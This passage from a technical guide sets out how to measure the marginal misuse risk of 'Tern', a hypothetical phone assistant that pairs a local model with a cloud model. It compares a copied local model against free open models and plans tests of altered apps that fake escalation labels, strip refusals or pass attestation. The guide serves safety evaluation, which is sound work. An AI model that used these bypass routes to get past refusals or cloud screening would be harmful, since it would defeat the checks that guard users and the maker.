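The 3,000 local answers include many that an attacker could get without Tern. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what existing technology already allows. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, present evidence of the marginal risk, judge how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and Bommasani found too little research at the time to characterise the marginal risk well. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model's risk with that of existing technology.

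Tern's local model usefully answers 3,000 of the 10,000 requests. Suppose a free model of similar size, without refusals, answers 2,900, including 2,700 that Tern's model also answers. Tern's model then adds 300 answers. Subtracting 2,900 from 3,000 would give only 100, because it also subtracts the 200 requests that only the free model answers.

The comparison with the free model also changes how serious each path looks. The free model fails on 7,100 requests. If the cloud's rates are the same for these requests, a cloud that accepts the label answers 2,840 of them, and one that screens again answers 355. Before the comparison, the local model's 3,000 answers looked almost as serious as the 4,000 from a cloud that accepts the label. After it, accepting the label adds more than nine times as much misuse as copying and altering the local model.

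Gemini Nano is the clearest 2026 example of a local model with a free equivalent. Chou and Chang (2026) wrote in April, in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, that Google's open Gemma 4 models are the foundation of Gemini Nano 4. Keverenge (2026) reported in August, in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, that Google listed seven phones that support it. Someone who copied the model from one of those phones would have weights closely related to ones Google already gives away. The finished versions differ somewhat because Google adds performance optimisations, so an assessor should test both before treating them as equivalent. Chrome may also adopt Gemma 4, since Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* invites members to test it with the browser's built-in AI features.

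Google DeepMind reports that the two phone-sized versions of Gemma 4 score 43.4% and 58.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The largest version scores 84.3%, is also free, and runs on a workstation, so an attacker with a powerful enough computer has a much better option than a model copied from a phone. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) reports that the model now in Chrome reached 86% accuracy on a tool-calling test, but rates its overall performance far below that of large frontier models.

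Microsoft's Edge browser could become a similar case. Its built-in features first used a model called Phi-4-mini, according to Microsoft (2026). Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported that a smaller, faster model, Aion-1.0-Instruct, would come to Hugging Face in July. If Microsoft published those weights as planned, an attacker gains nothing by copying them from a computer.

Free models that run on phones have also become much larger. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* describes a 27-billion-weight model that its maker, PrismML, compressed to about 3.9 GB. The compressed version generates about 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. PrismML says it keeps 90% of the original's performance overall, but less in following instructions and using tools. These are the company's own measurements, but a model with nine times as many weights as Tern's is likely to be a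 strong alternative for an attacker.

The comparison has to include how much effort each model takes to set up, as well as how capable it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models. If an altered Tern takes one tap to install and a free model takes an afternoon to set up, Tern may increase misuse even though the free model is more capable. This difference in effort disappears if someone has already published an equally convenient app that runs a free model without refusals.

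Comparing Tern only with the latest free models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Tse and colleagues warn that if every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can become large even though each developer finds the added risk small. Tern's maker should therefore also compare it with a fixed baseline, such as the best free model from the year Tern was launched.

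### Misuse, lost property and harm to the owner

Copying a product's weights can add almost no misuse and still lose its maker a lot of money. Suppose Tern's maker fine-tuned Gemma 4 on £400,000 worth of licensed business correspondence. The copied weights would give an attacker few harmful abilities that the free model lacks, but a competitor could use them to benefit from the correspondence without licensing it. The maker should measure this loss in money and in the time it would take a competitor to catch up. Encrypting the weights might be worthwhile for this reason alone, even if it left the 3,350 unchanged.

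Apple's Core Advanced may be another example. It came last of four in maths when Simon tested it alongside open models on the same Mac. But shortly after a long request, it and its safety models used 2.0 GiB of memory, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class built in the usual way. A copy would probably interest a competitor more than someone seeking help with a difficult harmful task, although much of the memory saving comes from Apple's software and chips as well as from the weights.

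Harm to the phone's owner needs a separate test, because the 10,000 requests cover only cases where the person asking is the attacker. For an altered Tern that harms the person who installs it, the assessor should find out whether the phone or the app store blocks the installation, what warning the user sees, and how long the app keeps working after the maker discovers it. The availability of a free model of similar ability doesn't reduce this harm, because the victim trusted the name Tern. These three results use different units, so combining them into a single risk score would hide which one needs attention.

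### Tests on the provider's own devices

The maker can run all the tests on phones it owns, with test accounts and a separate copy of the server. For the most dangerous subjects, it can substitute harmless questions that require similar knowledge.

| What to test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Unaltered app, with harmful requests and their harmless twins | Share escalated, useful answers on each path, and harmless requests wrongly refused |
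| App that never escalates | Useful local answers with the model's refusals intact |
| Local model without refusals, on an isolated computer | Useful local answers, and the success rate on harmless twins |
| App that sends false labels, then one that leaves out history | Useful cloud answers in each case |
| A known set of altered phones | How many pass attestation, and which alterations they have |
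| The same harmful requests on both altered paths | Requests that succeed on at least one |

The model without refusals also needs protection, so only a few people should have access to it, and the maker should delete it when the tests end.

Small samples can make a result look more precise than it is. If 10 of 50 altered phones pass attestation, the estimated refusal rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The 100 cloud answers in the example could then be anywhere from about 55 to 165. This range also assumes that the 50 phones resemble those that attackers use. If all ten that passed had the same alteration, anyone who knows that alteration may get through every time.

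Large sets of requests can also mislead if many of the requests are rewordings of each other. With 10,000 unrelated requests, a measured rate of 5% is accurate to within about half a percentage point. If the set instead contains 200 requests in 50 wordings each, and all wordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the margin is closer to three points. *Lumen-bench* accounts for a similar problem by keeping all of a model's results together when it calculates uncertainty.

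A small maker can start with fewer requests. If none of 300 unrelated requests succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean up to 100 successes in 10,000 requests.

### What to report

The report should name the attacker, the phones, and the versions of the app, the guard, both models and the operating system. It should also list which safeguards the assessor marked as failed, how many attempts each request got, how the graders defined a useful answer, and which free models they used for comparison. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open weights than for models behind a controlled service, and that reports should reflect this. The same applies to a local model that an attacker can copy.

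For Tern, the main result might read: "An owner with root access who alters the app can get useful answers to about 3,350 of our 10,000 test requests, compared with 650 on an unaltered phone. The figure could be between 3,000 and 3,500, depending on how many requests both models answer usefully. A free model also gives 2,700 of the local model's 3,000 answers. We have not tested phones that use a leaked attestation key."

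AISI recommends involving third parties, either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. It also suggests sharing the justification with relevant outsiders and publishing a version without sensitive details. A public version for Tern could include all the figures above but leave out which alteration passed attestation.

### When to repeat the tests

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, the later training, the model's design, its tools or the way it is released. Changes outside the company matter as well. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the examples of new software for building agents and newly discovered ways around safeguards. In a cascade, most changes affect only some of the figures:

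| Change | Figures to measure again |
|---|---|
| New local weights | The local 20% and 30%, and the comparison with free models |
| New local guard or routing rule | The 90% escalated, and the local 20% |
| New cloud model or cloud guard | The cloud's 5% and 40% |
| New search tool or document library on the phone | The local 20% and 30%, with the tool switched on |
| New operating system or attestation rule | The 80% of altered clients refused |
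| Strong new free model | The comparison only |
| Published altered copy of the app | Set-up time, and every figure for altered clients |

Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, and the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes a set limit. They allow one month for the response as a placeholder. This can work for Tern's cloud guard, which the maker can replace in a day, but not for local weights that someone has already copied. For those, the maker has to run the altered-model test before each release and leave a wider margin for attacks that nobody has found yet.
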